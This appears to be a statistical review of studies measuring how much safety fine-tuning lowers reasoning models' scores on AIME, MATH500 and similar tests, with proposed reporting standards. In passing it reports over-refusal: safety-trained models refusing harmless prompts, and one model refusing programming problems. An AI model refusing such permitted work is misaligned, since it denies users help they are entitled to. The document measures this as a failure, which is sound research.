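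The base score of 14 problems (46.7%) is probably too low. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, ran the same base model four times and measured 71.7%, or 21.5 problems. The 25-point gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 8,000-token limit could explain the gap if it cut off many of the base model's solutions and fewer of the STAR-1 model's. SafeChain's 60.0% looks like a gain only beside the low base score, and it is 12 to 13 points below what the other two groups measured before any safety training.

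The safety gains are also hard to compare because the judges differ. The untrained R1-7B's reported rate of safe responses to StrongReject requests was 26.5% (In and colleagues), 36.1% (Wang, Tu and colleagues), 40.1% (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) and 52.1% (Sun and colleagues).

### How many large swings chance would produce

In and colleagues tested five sizes of R1 model with five training datasets, which makes 25 comparisons on AIME24. If each score has a standard deviation of five points between runs, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 7.1 points, or 2.1 problems. The table shows how many score changes of each size we would expect by chance if no dataset had any effect.

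| Change in either direction | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more problems | 6.0 | 4 |
| 4 or more problems | 2.5 | 3 |
| 6 or more problems | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 or more problems | 0.01 | 1 |

Chance could have produced every swing except R1-7B's loss of eight problems after SafeChain training, and even that exception is uncertain. Given the 9.2-point spread that Yuan and colleagues measured for this model's greedy scores, a change of eight problems would occur by chance in about one comparison in eighteen.

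A researcher who makes many comparisons can also require stronger evidence for each. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, here 25, giving a threshold of 0.2%. In a two-sided sign test, a model that gains no problems must lose at least ten for the drop to be significant at that level. The loss of eight has a p-value of 0.008 at best, so it does not meet the threshold.

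Other tests suggest that this model did get worse. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, it solved 106 instead of 127, a drop of 2.6 standard errors. It also solved 20 fewer MATH500 problems. But no other group's SafeChain version of R1-7B lost nearly as much on AIME24, so the damage may come from one training run rather than the dataset.

The five comparisons at each size also share one base score. All five datasets appear to lower the 7B model's AIME24 score, and none appears to lower the 32B model's. Base scores that were high by chance at 7B and low by chance at 32B would produce this pattern. Averaging each dataset's effect over all five sizes reduces this problem. The table gives the average changes in points, which have standard errors of about 3.2 on AIME24 and 1.2 on MATH500.

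| Safety data | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | −3.3 | −5.0 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | −6.0 | −1.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| STAR-1 | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| AltTrain | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Only DirectRefusal's loss on MATH500 is clearly larger than its error, at about four standard errors. DirectRefusal lowered the scores of four of the five models by 4.0 to 9.2 points. In et al. say that their own dataset, AltTrain, has a minimal effect on reasoning. The averages are consistent with that claim, but also with a loss of about two points on MATH500 or four on AIME24.

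### Where STAR-1's average loss comes from

Wang, Tu and colleagues estimate that STAR-1 lowers reasoning accuracy by an average of 1.1 points across five R1 models and five tests. They weight every test equally, so AIME24 counts as much as MMLU-Pro, which has 12,102 questions in their version.

| Test | Questions | Average change over five models (points) | Approximate standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
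| AIME24 | 30 | −3.3 | 3.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −1.6 | 2.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| MATH500 | 500 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,102 | +0.2 | 0.3 |

AIME24 accounts for about 0.7 points of the 1.1-point average loss, based on five fewer correct answers in 150. The average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so it is consistent with anything from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 2.9. The apparent loss shrinks steadily as the tests get larger, and the largest test shows none.

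AIME24 results from different papers are compatible with a safety tax of one or two points and with no tax. In the 13 comparisons that appear to use single runs, STAR-1 models solved nine fewer problems in total, an average loss of 2.3 points with a standard error of 2.0. The two R1 comparisons with sixteen runs show an average loss of 0.1 points.

### Whether SAVeR² eliminates the tax

Sun and colleagues make a stronger claim for SAVeR², which they describe as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". At each training step, the method calculates a safety gradient gₛ and a reasoning gradient gᵣ, which show how changing the weights would affect each goal. If the two conflict, meaning that gₛ·gᵣ is negative, it replaces the safety gradient with

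gₛ − (gₛ·gᵣ/‖gᵣ‖²)gᵣ.

This removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning. The rest is at right angles to the reasoning gradient, so a very small step along it leaves reasoning almost unchanged.

Real steps are not infinitely small. Sun and colleagues prove that the total tax is at most

(L/2) × Σ ηₜ²‖dₜ‖²,

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, dₜ is the combined direction of the update, and L limits how quickly the reasoning gradient can change. This bound is above zero, and they do not estimate L. It also applies to reasoning problems like those in the training data, which AIME24 and LiveCodeBench may not resemble. And it leaves out a warm-up stage in which the model imitates 100 safety responses without any protection for reasoning.

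The claim therefore depends on the test scores. R1-7B solved 17 AIME24 problems both before and after training. If these are single runs, the 95% interval for the true change is -14 to +14 percentage points. Together, the three smaller models solved 46 of 90 problems before training and 48 after, a gain of 2.2 points with a standard error of 4.1.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, R1-7B solved 66 of 166 LiveCodeBench problems before safety training and 56 after it. This drop of 6.0 percentage points is weak evidence of a tax, because its standard error is 5.3 points if the errors are independent. The base score may also have been high by chance. Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested the same base model on LiveCodeBench's 166 problems from the same months and measured 33.1%, or 55 problems, one fewer than Sun and colleagues found after safety training. All seven safety-trained versions of R1-7B in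 Sun and colleagues' comparison scored below the base model, as would be expected if the base score was high by chance.

If the drop is real, most of it may have come before the gradient correction began. A version with only supervised training, probably the model after the warm-up, solved 58 problems.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, are harder to reconcile with the claim. R1-14B fell from 67.65% to 64.55%, the 1.5B model fell by 1.4 points, and the full-size R1 fell by 1.3. Only the 7B model improved, by 1.8 points. If Sun and colleagues used the whole test of about 14,000 questions, the 14B model's drop is more than five standard errors. Answer format could explain the drops, and MMLU tests knowledge more than long reasoning, but Sun and colleagues count MMLU as part of general capability.

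They also trained R1-7B without the gradient correction, and it solved 54 LiveCodeBench problems instead of 56 and scored 90.60% on MATH500 instead of 93.06%. A score of 93.06% would be 465.3 problems out of 500, so it is either an average over several runs or a misprint. The MATH500 difference is about 1.4 standard errors. The correction may help, but these tests are too small to show that it removes the tax.

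Training on mathematics and code alongside the safety data further complicates the comparison, because the mathematics and code could raise reasoning scores and hide a loss caused by the safety data. Comparing SAVeR² with a model given the same mathematics and code training but no safety training would separate the two effects.

### What sixteen runs show

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report the most precise AIME24 comparisons. Their method, Self-ReSET, trains a model to recover from its own unsafe reasoning. A separate guard model finds the first token at which the chain of thought becomes unsafe. Training then restarts the model from that point and rewards it if the final response is safe. Training also includes harmless requests and rewards the model on these only if it does not refuse.

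The table compares Self-ReSET with two other reinforcement learning methods by avg@16 on AIME24, in percent. DAPO uses the same rewards as Self-ReSET but without the restarts, and RECAP starts some responses from flawed reasoning prepared in advance.

| Safety training | R1-7B | R1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.9 | 44.4 | 60.0 |
| STAR-1 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 46.0 |
| SafeChain | 46.5 | 37.5 | 39.0 |
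| DAPO | 50.2 | 46.5 | 60.0 |
| RECAP | 52.1 | 43.5 | 62.1 |
| Self-ReSET | 52.9 | 47.1 | 62.3 |

With a run-to-run spread of five points, each difference has a standard error of 1.8 points. SafeChain lowered the two R1 scores by 5.4 and 6.9 points, or three to four standard errors, which is good evidence of a loss on these thirty problems. If we also allow for the choice of problems, again assuming that effects vary between problems by ten points, the drops are 2.1 and 2.7 standard errors.

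Qwen3-8B lost 14.0 points after training on STAR-1 and 21.0 after training on SafeChain, far too much to be chance. Its drops of 8.1 and 7.2 points on MATH500 confirm the loss. Huang and colleagues suggested that a model loses less when the safety data resemble its own writing. Both datasets contain responses by DeepSeek's R1 models, so the R1 models' small losses and Qwen3-8B's large ones fit that idea much better than the original evidence did.

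But Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-14B on safety responses written by R1, and its AIME24 score fell by only 1.6 points. Training settings may matter as much as which model wrote the responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used batches of 16 examples for two epochs, whereas Wang, Tu and colleagues used batches of 128 for five. With STAR-1, the smaller batches result in at least three times as many weight updates. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival method than their own.

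Self-ReSET raised AIME24 scores by 1.0, 2.7 and 2.3 points, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe reasoning as preserved or even enhanced. The AIME25 changes of −0.2, +0.4 and −0.8 points support "preserved" but not "enhanced." The average gain across both years is 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.7.

Pass@16 is reported only for the base models and the reinforcement learning methods. Self-ReSET changed it by at most one problem on AIME24 and two on AIME25. Pass@16 would have been more useful for SafeChain on Qwen3-8B, where it could help explain the large loss.

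### Short, template-based and missing reasoning

Huang and colleagues found the largest losses after training on refusals with almost no reasoning, which raises the question of how much reasoning safety data need. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained four models (R1-7B, R1-8B, R1-32B and Qwen3-14B) on different kinds of responses to the same pool of harmful questions, adding 100 harmless examples each time. They averaged AIME24 scores over four runs.

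Their datasets differ mainly in the chain of thought. R1 generated the long chains using its default prompt, a safety prompt from the earlier RealSafe project, or an improved prompt with an instruction to refuse without wavering. GPT-4o generated the short chains and the template chains, in which the model checks the request against eight categories of harm. The last dataset has an empty chain of thought and a stock refusal. The table averages results over the four models. Attack success is the percentage of attacks that drew a response Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful, and the other columns give changes in points.

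| Chain of thought in the safety data | Attack success | AIME24 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.8 | – | – | – |
| Long, default prompt | 40.8 | −1.7 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Long, RealSafe prompt | 11.5 | +1.7 | −1.5 | +0.9 |
| Long, improved prompt | 5.7 | −2.1 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| Short | 6.8 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| Template | 4.2 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Empty | 31.5 | −3.4 | −12.2 | −11.0 |

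The averages have standard errors of roughly 1.8, 1.0 and 2.6 points. Template reasoning lowered attack success from 58.8% to 4.2% with no clear loss on any test. Short reasoning did nearly as well, so a model does not seem to need long safety reasoning to keep its mathematical ability. Most scores still fell, and the improved prompt's loss on MATH500 is more than two standard errors, so small losses remain possible.

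The average losses from empty reasoning come mostly from two collapses. R1-32B fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH500 and from 71.7% to 52.5% on AIME24, but its LiveCodeBench score rose slightly. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench, while its AIME24 score stayed at 80.8%.

Both patterns are more likely to come from skipped reasoning, refusals or unreadable answers than from a general loss of reasoning. MATH500 is much easier than AIME24, so a model that still solves half of the AIME24 problems should solve far more than half of MATH500. A user would still lose the correct answers, but the fix might be as simple as making the model think before it answers.

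### Large losses, small losses and apparent gains

The table sorts the main claims by how well the evidence supports them. The error estimates for AIME assume a run-to-run spread of five points and apply only to those problems. The error estimates for other tests use the formula for independent scores.

| Group | Result | Change (points) | Change ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss | DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B, MATH500 (Huang and colleagues) | −42.8 | 17 |
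| Large loss | DirectRefusal, R1-7B, HumanEval (In and colleagues) | −46.3 | 9.5 |
| Large loss | Empty reasoning, R1-32B, MATH500 (Zhang, Loye and colleagues) | −40.0 | 16 |
| Large loss | SafeChain, Qwen3-8B, AIME24 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) | −21.0 | 12 |
| Small loss | SafeChain, R1-7B, AIME24 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) | −5.4 | 3.1 |
| Small loss | STAR-1, five models, five tests (Wang, Tu and colleagues) | −1.1 | 1.2 |
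| Small loss | SAVeR², R1-7B, LiveCodeBench (Sun and colleagues) | −6.0 | 1.1 |
| Apparent gain | SafeChain, R1-32B, AIME24 (In and colleagues) | +13.3 | 1.9 |
| Apparent gain | Self-ReSET, three models, AIME24 and AIME25 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) | +0.9 | 1.3 |
| Apparent gain | SAVeR², three models, AIME24 (Sun and colleagues) | +2.2 | 0.5 |

The large losses remain significant after any reasonable correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence for a large loss is strongest for full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, because Huang and colleagues found large drops and Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that it lowered accuracy. The HumanEval result from In and colleagues, a fall from 77.4% to 31.1%, is less certain. They do not say whether they fully fine-tuned their DirectRefusal models, and only the 7B model collapsed, while the other four R1 models changed by between −2.4 and +4.3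 points. Refusals of programming problems, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw in their own models, may explain much of the 7B result.

Most of the small losses remain unresolved. The best evidence is for SafeChain's effect on the R1 models, but it comes from one trained model of each size. None of the apparent gains is good evidence that safety training improves reasoning.

### The case for a general tax and the case against it

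The case for a general safety tax draws on the most precise measurements of supervised fine-tuning. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, STAR-1 and SafeChain lowered MATH500 scores in all six comparisons, by 1.3 to 8.1 points, and AIME24 scores in five of six. DirectRefusal harmed reasoning in tests by several laboratories, on models from different developers. Many of the studies that found no tax could not have detected a loss of five points, and one of them may have missed losses because of a short length limit. On this view, the tax is nearly always present, and gentler methods only make it too small for the usual tests to detect.

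The reinforcement learning results are the best evidence against this view. DAPO, RECAP and Self-ReSET provide nine comparisons on AIME24 and nine on AIME25, and the average change across all eighteen is 0.0 points. The standard error of that average is about 0.6 points if we consider only these sixty problems, and perhaps 1.4 if we generalize to similar problems. None of the nine MATH500 scores fell. The safety gains were also large. Self-ReSET raised R1-7B's share of safe responses on StrongReject from 40.1% to 97.5%. The model's compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts also rose, from 91.2% to 96.4%, so it did not become safer by refusing everything.

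The case against a general tax is stronger, because a tax that always came with safety training should have appeared in these models too. The large losses also vary so much between datasets, models and tests that they look more like damage from particular training methods than a fixed effect of refusing harmful requests. But the evidence for a tax near zero covers only mathematics, three models of seven or eight billion parameters, and apparently one training run per method. It also comes from a kind of training that takes more compute. A typical run took Zhang, Zhang and colleagues about 150 GPU-hours, whereas Wang, Tu and colleagues trained an 8B model on STAR-1 in 45 minutes on eight smaller GPUs.

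## What to report so that claims can be compared

Finding "no significant drop" in accuracy after safety training does not show that there is no safety tax, because a small test can miss a large loss. Suppose a base model and its safety-trained version each solve twelve AIME24 problems in a single run. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the measured difference of zero has a standard error of 7.1 points, so a true loss of 10 points is still plausible. Showing that a tax is small requires a different kind of test, and readers can check the result only if the study reports enough detail.

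### Testing whether a loss is small enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing has changed, so noisy data favor the claim of no tax. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the loss is at least as large as some margin, and the data have to rule that out. Medical researchers use it to show that a gentler treatment is not much worse than an established one.

Researchers begin by setting the margin before they see any results, because otherwise they could pick one that their data happen to satisfy. A margin of 3 points is slightly less than one AIME problem. Researchers can also compare the margin with the gain from reasoning training. In Huang and colleagues' tests, s1.1-32B scored 23.3 points higher on AIME24 than the ordinary Qwen model, so a safety-trained version that lost less than 3 points would keep at least 87% of that gain.

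Researchers then estimate the paired difference by subtracting each problem's share of correct answers after safety training from its share before, and averaging the results over all problems. The standard error depends on what they want to claim. If the claim covers only these problems, the standard error is s√(2/k), where s is the standard deviation of the benchmark score between runs and k is the number of runs per model. If the claim extends to similar problems, it is the standard deviation of the per-problem differences divided by the square root of the number of problems.

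Finally, they calculate an upper limit for the loss:

upper limit = measured loss + 1.645 × standard error.

If the upper end of a 90% interval for the loss is below the margin, the test rules out a loss as large as the margin at the 5% level.

On a fixed AIME set with a spread of 5 points, ruling out a 3-point loss takes about 35 runs per model. If the true loss is zero, the measured loss will be below 0.84 standard errors in 80% of experiments. To pass that often, the study needs 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors to fit within the margin:

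2.49 × 5 × √(2/k) ≤ 3, so k ≥ 34.4.

With 35 runs, the standard error is 1.2 points and the upper limit is 2.0 points above the measured loss. A measured loss of 0.6 points passes because its upper limit, 2.6, is below 3. A measured loss of 1.5 points has an upper limit of 3.5 and fails, but this does not show that the true loss is 3 points or more.

A 5-point margin requires 13 runs, and a 2-point margin requires 78. A small true loss also increases the number of runs needed. If safety training lowers the score by one point, showing that the loss is less than three points takes 78 runs.

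The table shows four possible results with a 3-point margin. A negative loss is a gain.

| Measured loss (points) | Standard error (points) | 90% interval for the loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | −1.5 to 2.5 | Any loss is smaller than 3 points |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 to 2.8 | There is a loss, but it is smaller than 3 points |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | −2.9 to 6.9 | Inconclusive |
| 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 | The loss is larger than 3 points |

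An ordinary test would find no significant drop in the first or third row, although the first is good evidence that the tax is small and the third is hardly evidence at all.

The same calculation gives different upper limits on the loss for some of the published results. R1-7B gained 1.0 point on AIME24 after Self-ReSET training, and with sixteen runs per model, this rules out a loss of more than about 1.9 points on those problems. The same model's AIME24 score did not change after SAVeR² training, but if that comparison rests on single runs, the upper limit is 11.6 points. STAR-1's average loss was 1.1 points, with an upper limit of only about 2.6 because the average combines 25 comparisons. It is too late to set a margin for these studies, but the limits show how large a loss each result can rule out.

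### Standards for any reasoning test

Published scores rest on very different procedures. Hochlehnert and colleagues collected the settings that developers of 21 open reasoning models had used for AIME24. The number of runs ranged from 1 to 64, the temperature from 0 to 0.7, and the length limit from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Such differences can change conclusions. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10–15% on several mathematics tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they retested the models. Besides the advice already described (at least ten seeds on small tests, settings tuned for each model, and answer matching that recognizes equivalent expressions), they recommend that researchers:

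- report the mean and standard deviation across runs;
- allow long outputs and use the model's own chat template;
- release the code, prompts and outputs, and describe the evaluation software;
- use a standard hardware and software set-up, for which they provide a ready-made software package and instructions for rented machines.

With a spread of 5 points, ten runs per model can rule out a loss of about 5.6 points on a fixed AIME set, but not a loss of 3 points. Studies that tune the settings should also report results at one shared setting.

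Smaller evaluation choices also belong in the report. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), which argues that evaluation design can lead to overclaiming, specifies which copy of each dataset it uses, whether the instruction comes before or after the question, and the order of the answer options in GPQA Diamond. By default, it generates 64 answers per question, each with a new random seed.

Answer matching also needs care. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new mathematics competitions. Its software flags suspiciously short outputs, answers it cannot read, and responses where it failed to extract a right answer that appears in the reasoning. A language model also marks every answer, and people inspect the cases where its mark differs from the software's. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same project,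 the software also asked a model to restate any answer that was in the wrong format. A safety-tax study could report accuracy before and after this restatement to show how much of the tax comes from formatting.

### What a safety-tax study needs to add

A study of safety training has more to report than a study of accuracy alone, because it also makes claims about refusals and a training method.

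| Item | What to publish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Per-problem results | Correct answers out of k on every problem, before and after | Readers cannot calculate the paired error |
| Unfinished responses | Share that reached the length limit, for each model | A short limit can hide or inflate the tax |
| Safety judge | Name, version, instructions, text judged, and error against human labels for each model | The choice of judge can halve the apparent safety gain |
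| Over-refusal | Refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | A model can look safe by refusing too much |
| Training seeds | Number of fine-tuned copies and the score of each | One lucky copy can stand for the whole method |
| Checkpoint rule | The rule, when the researchers chose it, and how many checkpoints they tested | The best of several equal checkpoints looks better than it is |

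The human labels used to check the safety judge need checking too. Dekoninck and colleagues compared a language-model judge with a person on 100 responses to false mathematical claims. Their judgments differed on five, and a review found that the person was wrong on three of those.

The number of responses per harmful request should depend on the temperature. Larsen suggests one response with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

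Reporting results by type of harm would also help, since some types give much less consistent results. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses received the same label. 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the self-harm requests. Two studies with different shares of copyright requests could therefore report different harmful-response rates for the same model.

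### A model results table

The numbers below are invented. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for safety, each with a different seed. They ran the base model 48 times and each copy 16 times on the sixty problems in AIME25 and AIME26. Every run used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. They measured safety with 1,000 harmful requests and a named version of a classifier. People labeled 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses from the base model, and the same number of each from the safety-trained copies.

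| Measure | Base model | Safety-trained, average of three | Change in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, these sixty problems | 41.2% | 40.1% | −1.1 (−2.3 to +0.1) |
| Accuracy, similar problems in general | 41.2% | 40.1% | −1.1 (−3.5 to +1.3) |
| Run-to-run spread | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | – |
| Responses that reached the length limit | 2.1% | 1.8% | −0.3 |
| Harmful responses, according to the classifier | 52.0% | 9.0% | −43.0 |
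| Harmful responses, corrected with human labels | 53.7% | 9.9% | −43.8 (−47.6 to −40.0) |
| Refusals of 250 harmless prompts | 3.2% | 9.6% | +6.4 (+2.8 to +10.0) |

The researchers could summarize these results as follows:

> Safety fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on these sixty problems. The upper limit for the loss is 2.3 points, below the 3-point margin we set before testing. For similar problems, the upper limit is 3.5 points, so a 3-point loss remains possible. The three copies scored 39.2%, 40.1% and 41.0%, which is no more variation than we would expect from run-to-run noise. Harmful responses fell from 53.7% to 9.9%, but refusals of harmless prompts tripled. For each copy, we used the first checkpoint with a harmful-response rate below 10% on a separate set of requests. We have published the results for every problem and request.

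The two accuracy intervals differ because the second allows the effect of safety training to vary between problems, here with a standard deviation of 10 points. Both intervals describe the average of these three copies, which are too few to estimate precisely how much further copies would vary.

### Dividing a fixed computing budget

Suppose a study can collect about 960 answers from each model, either through many runs of a few problems or fewer runs of many problems. The table shows the smallest loss that each plan would rule out 80% of the time if there were no true loss. It assumes all the problems are about as noisy as AIME24's, with a spread of 5 points per thirty problems, and that the effect of safety training varies between problems by 10 points.

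| Problems | Runs per model | Loss ruled out on these problems (points) | Loss ruled out on similar problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (one AIME year) | 32 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 60 (two years) | 16 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 120 (four years) | 8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 193 (several competitions) | 5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 960 | 1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The third column does not change, because run noise depends on the total number of answers. Adding problems improves only the more general claim, and the first few additions help most. Going from one AIME year to two lowers the limit by a full point without extra computation. Going from 193 problems to 960 lowers it by less than half a point, and finding 960 suitable problems would be hard.

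Messing compared ways of allocating a budget of model calls when estimating models' accuracy on MMLU. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the calls on new questions first and then, when the questions ran out, on new wordings of the prompt. Repeated runs are less wasteful for measuring a safety tax, but new problems still work at least as well.

Larger tests are a good choice only if they are hard enough. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, R1-7B scored 94.1% on MATH500 but 67.3% on OlympiadBench, a collection of harder competition problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model scored 52.4% on OlympiadBench. The run-to-run spread there was usually about 1 point, so three runs of each model could rule out a loss of about 2 points on those problems. A loss is easier to detect when the base score is between roughly 30% and 70%.

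The safety budget involves a similar choice between scoring more responses and using more judges. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, having several judges score fewer responses gave a 9% lower standard error than having one judge score all of them, at the same cost. Going from three judges and three wordings of their instructions to five wordings and eight repeats cost about thirteen times as much but reduced the error by only another 5%.

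### Contaminated problems

Models may also have seen older problems or their answers during training. Balunovic and colleagues checked for this by comparing models with human contestants. They expected a model's 2024 score to match about the same percentile of contestants as its 2025 score. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on AIME24, and one early Qwen reasoning model scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition run by Harvard and MIT students.

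Contamination can bias the measured safety tax in either direction. A model that has memorized an answer may still produce it after its reasoning has deteriorated, which hides the tax. If safety training erases the memorized answer, the score falls even though the model's reasoning is intact.

Developers can also overfit to a test by repeatedly choosing training methods that produce high scores on it. Hochlehnert and colleagues found signs of this in models trained with reinforcement learning. One of these models, LIMR, scored 10.0 points higher than its starting model on AIME24 but 0.9 points lower on AIME25.

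The simplest remedy is to use problems that appeared after the base model. DeepSeek released its R1 models in January 2025, before that year's AIME. Balunovic and colleagues collected 130 final-answer problems from four competitions held later that year, and AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026 add 63 more, giving the 193 problems in the budget table. New competitions are not entirely free of contamination. Balunovic and colleagues found eight AIME25 problems online in similar form, though most were easy. Researchers who mix mathematics data into their safety training also need to check that the mixture does not contain the test problems.

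### How leaderboards report uncertainty

In 2025, the public leaderboard MathArena averaged four answers per problem and gave 95% intervals for accuracy and rank. GPT-5 scored 91.25% ± 2.4 across the four competitions, with a rank interval of first to fourth. The rank intervals come from a paired test that compares models problem by problem, which is also the right approach for measuring a safety tax.

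The accuracy intervals are less reliable because they treat all 520 answers as independent. If GPT-5 gave the same result on all four attempts at each problem, the correct interval for accuracy on new problems would be twice as wide, about ±4.9 percentage points. The published interval is too wide for accuracy on these 130 problems alone.

MathArena has since retired its competition tests, including AIME 2026, because the leading models had saturated them and contamination was a concern. It now uses questions from recent research papers. The main results table that Dekoninck and colleagues published in 2026 has no intervals, and the number of attempts varies by model and test. But the project publishes the models' outputs, so readers can calculate paired errors themselves.

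Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard combined AIME24 and AIME25 and ran every model eight times, but it reports scores to a hundredth of a point without uncertainty intervals. Its top two scores, 98.13% and 96.88%, differ by six answers out of 480. Vals AI has archived the test as saturated. The UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2025* page reports a standard error with each accuracy score. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* addresses AIME's small size by pooling 45 problems from three mock exams. It uses a language model to accept correct answers in the wrong format.

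Epoch AI has also compared the GPQA Diamond scores developers report with its own measurements. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points. The difference is far from significant, but as with a safety tax, this does not show that the two scores agree closely. The 90% interval for Google's score minus Epoch AI's runs from −2.7 to +5.9 points.

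### Objections and priorities

The most obvious objection is that this reporting takes too much money, time and compute. Ruling out a 3-point loss on one AIME set takes 35 runs of each model, or 2,100 answers. Those answers would cost about $113 with DeepSeek's full-size R1, which Vals AI lists at about 10,000 tokens per problem and $5.40 per million output tokens. The smaller models in most safety-tax studies should cost less. Human labeling takes more effort, but the 800 labels in the invented study would take about 13 hours at one minute each. Repeated training is the most serious burden. Fine-tuning that takes minutes is easy to repeat, but training three copies of a model with reinforcement learning could take 450 GPU-hours.

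Balunovic and colleagues defend small tests. They argue that competitions of this size rank human contestants reliably enough, and they report correlations above 0.8 between models' rankings on AIME, HMMT and a third competition. They also drew repeated four-run averages for several models and found that the scores varied little. But these models' scores often differ by tens of points, while a safety tax, the difference between two versions of one model, may be only a point or two.

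The choice of margin is also partly arbitrary. One developer might accept a 5-point loss for a large gain in safety, while another could not accept a 2-point loss. Publishing the whole interval lets each developer apply their own margin. Fixing a margin in advance still prevents researchers from choosing one to suit their results.

Publishing every output could spread harmful instructions. Researchers can avoid this by releasing the mathematics outputs in full but only the labels for responses to harmful requests, and sharing those responses with other safety researchers on request.

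AIME is still hard enough for the small open models in most of these studies, as R1-7B averaged only 39.0% on AIME25. The leading models score above 95% on AIME, so MathArena's research questions are a better choice for newer models. The three current sets of final-answer questions contain 157 problems, and DeepSeek V4.1 scored between 38% and 45% on them.

When resources are short, the per-problem results and exact settings should come first, because they take almost no effort to report and let others calculate the errors or combine studies. The next priority is at least sixteen runs of each model on sixty or more recent problems, then a test for over-refusal, which needs only a few hundred short responses. After that, a hundred human labels for each model would reveal any gross error by the safety judge. Extra training seeds can wait if training is expensive, provided the study presents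 its result as the tax of one trained model, not of the method in general.
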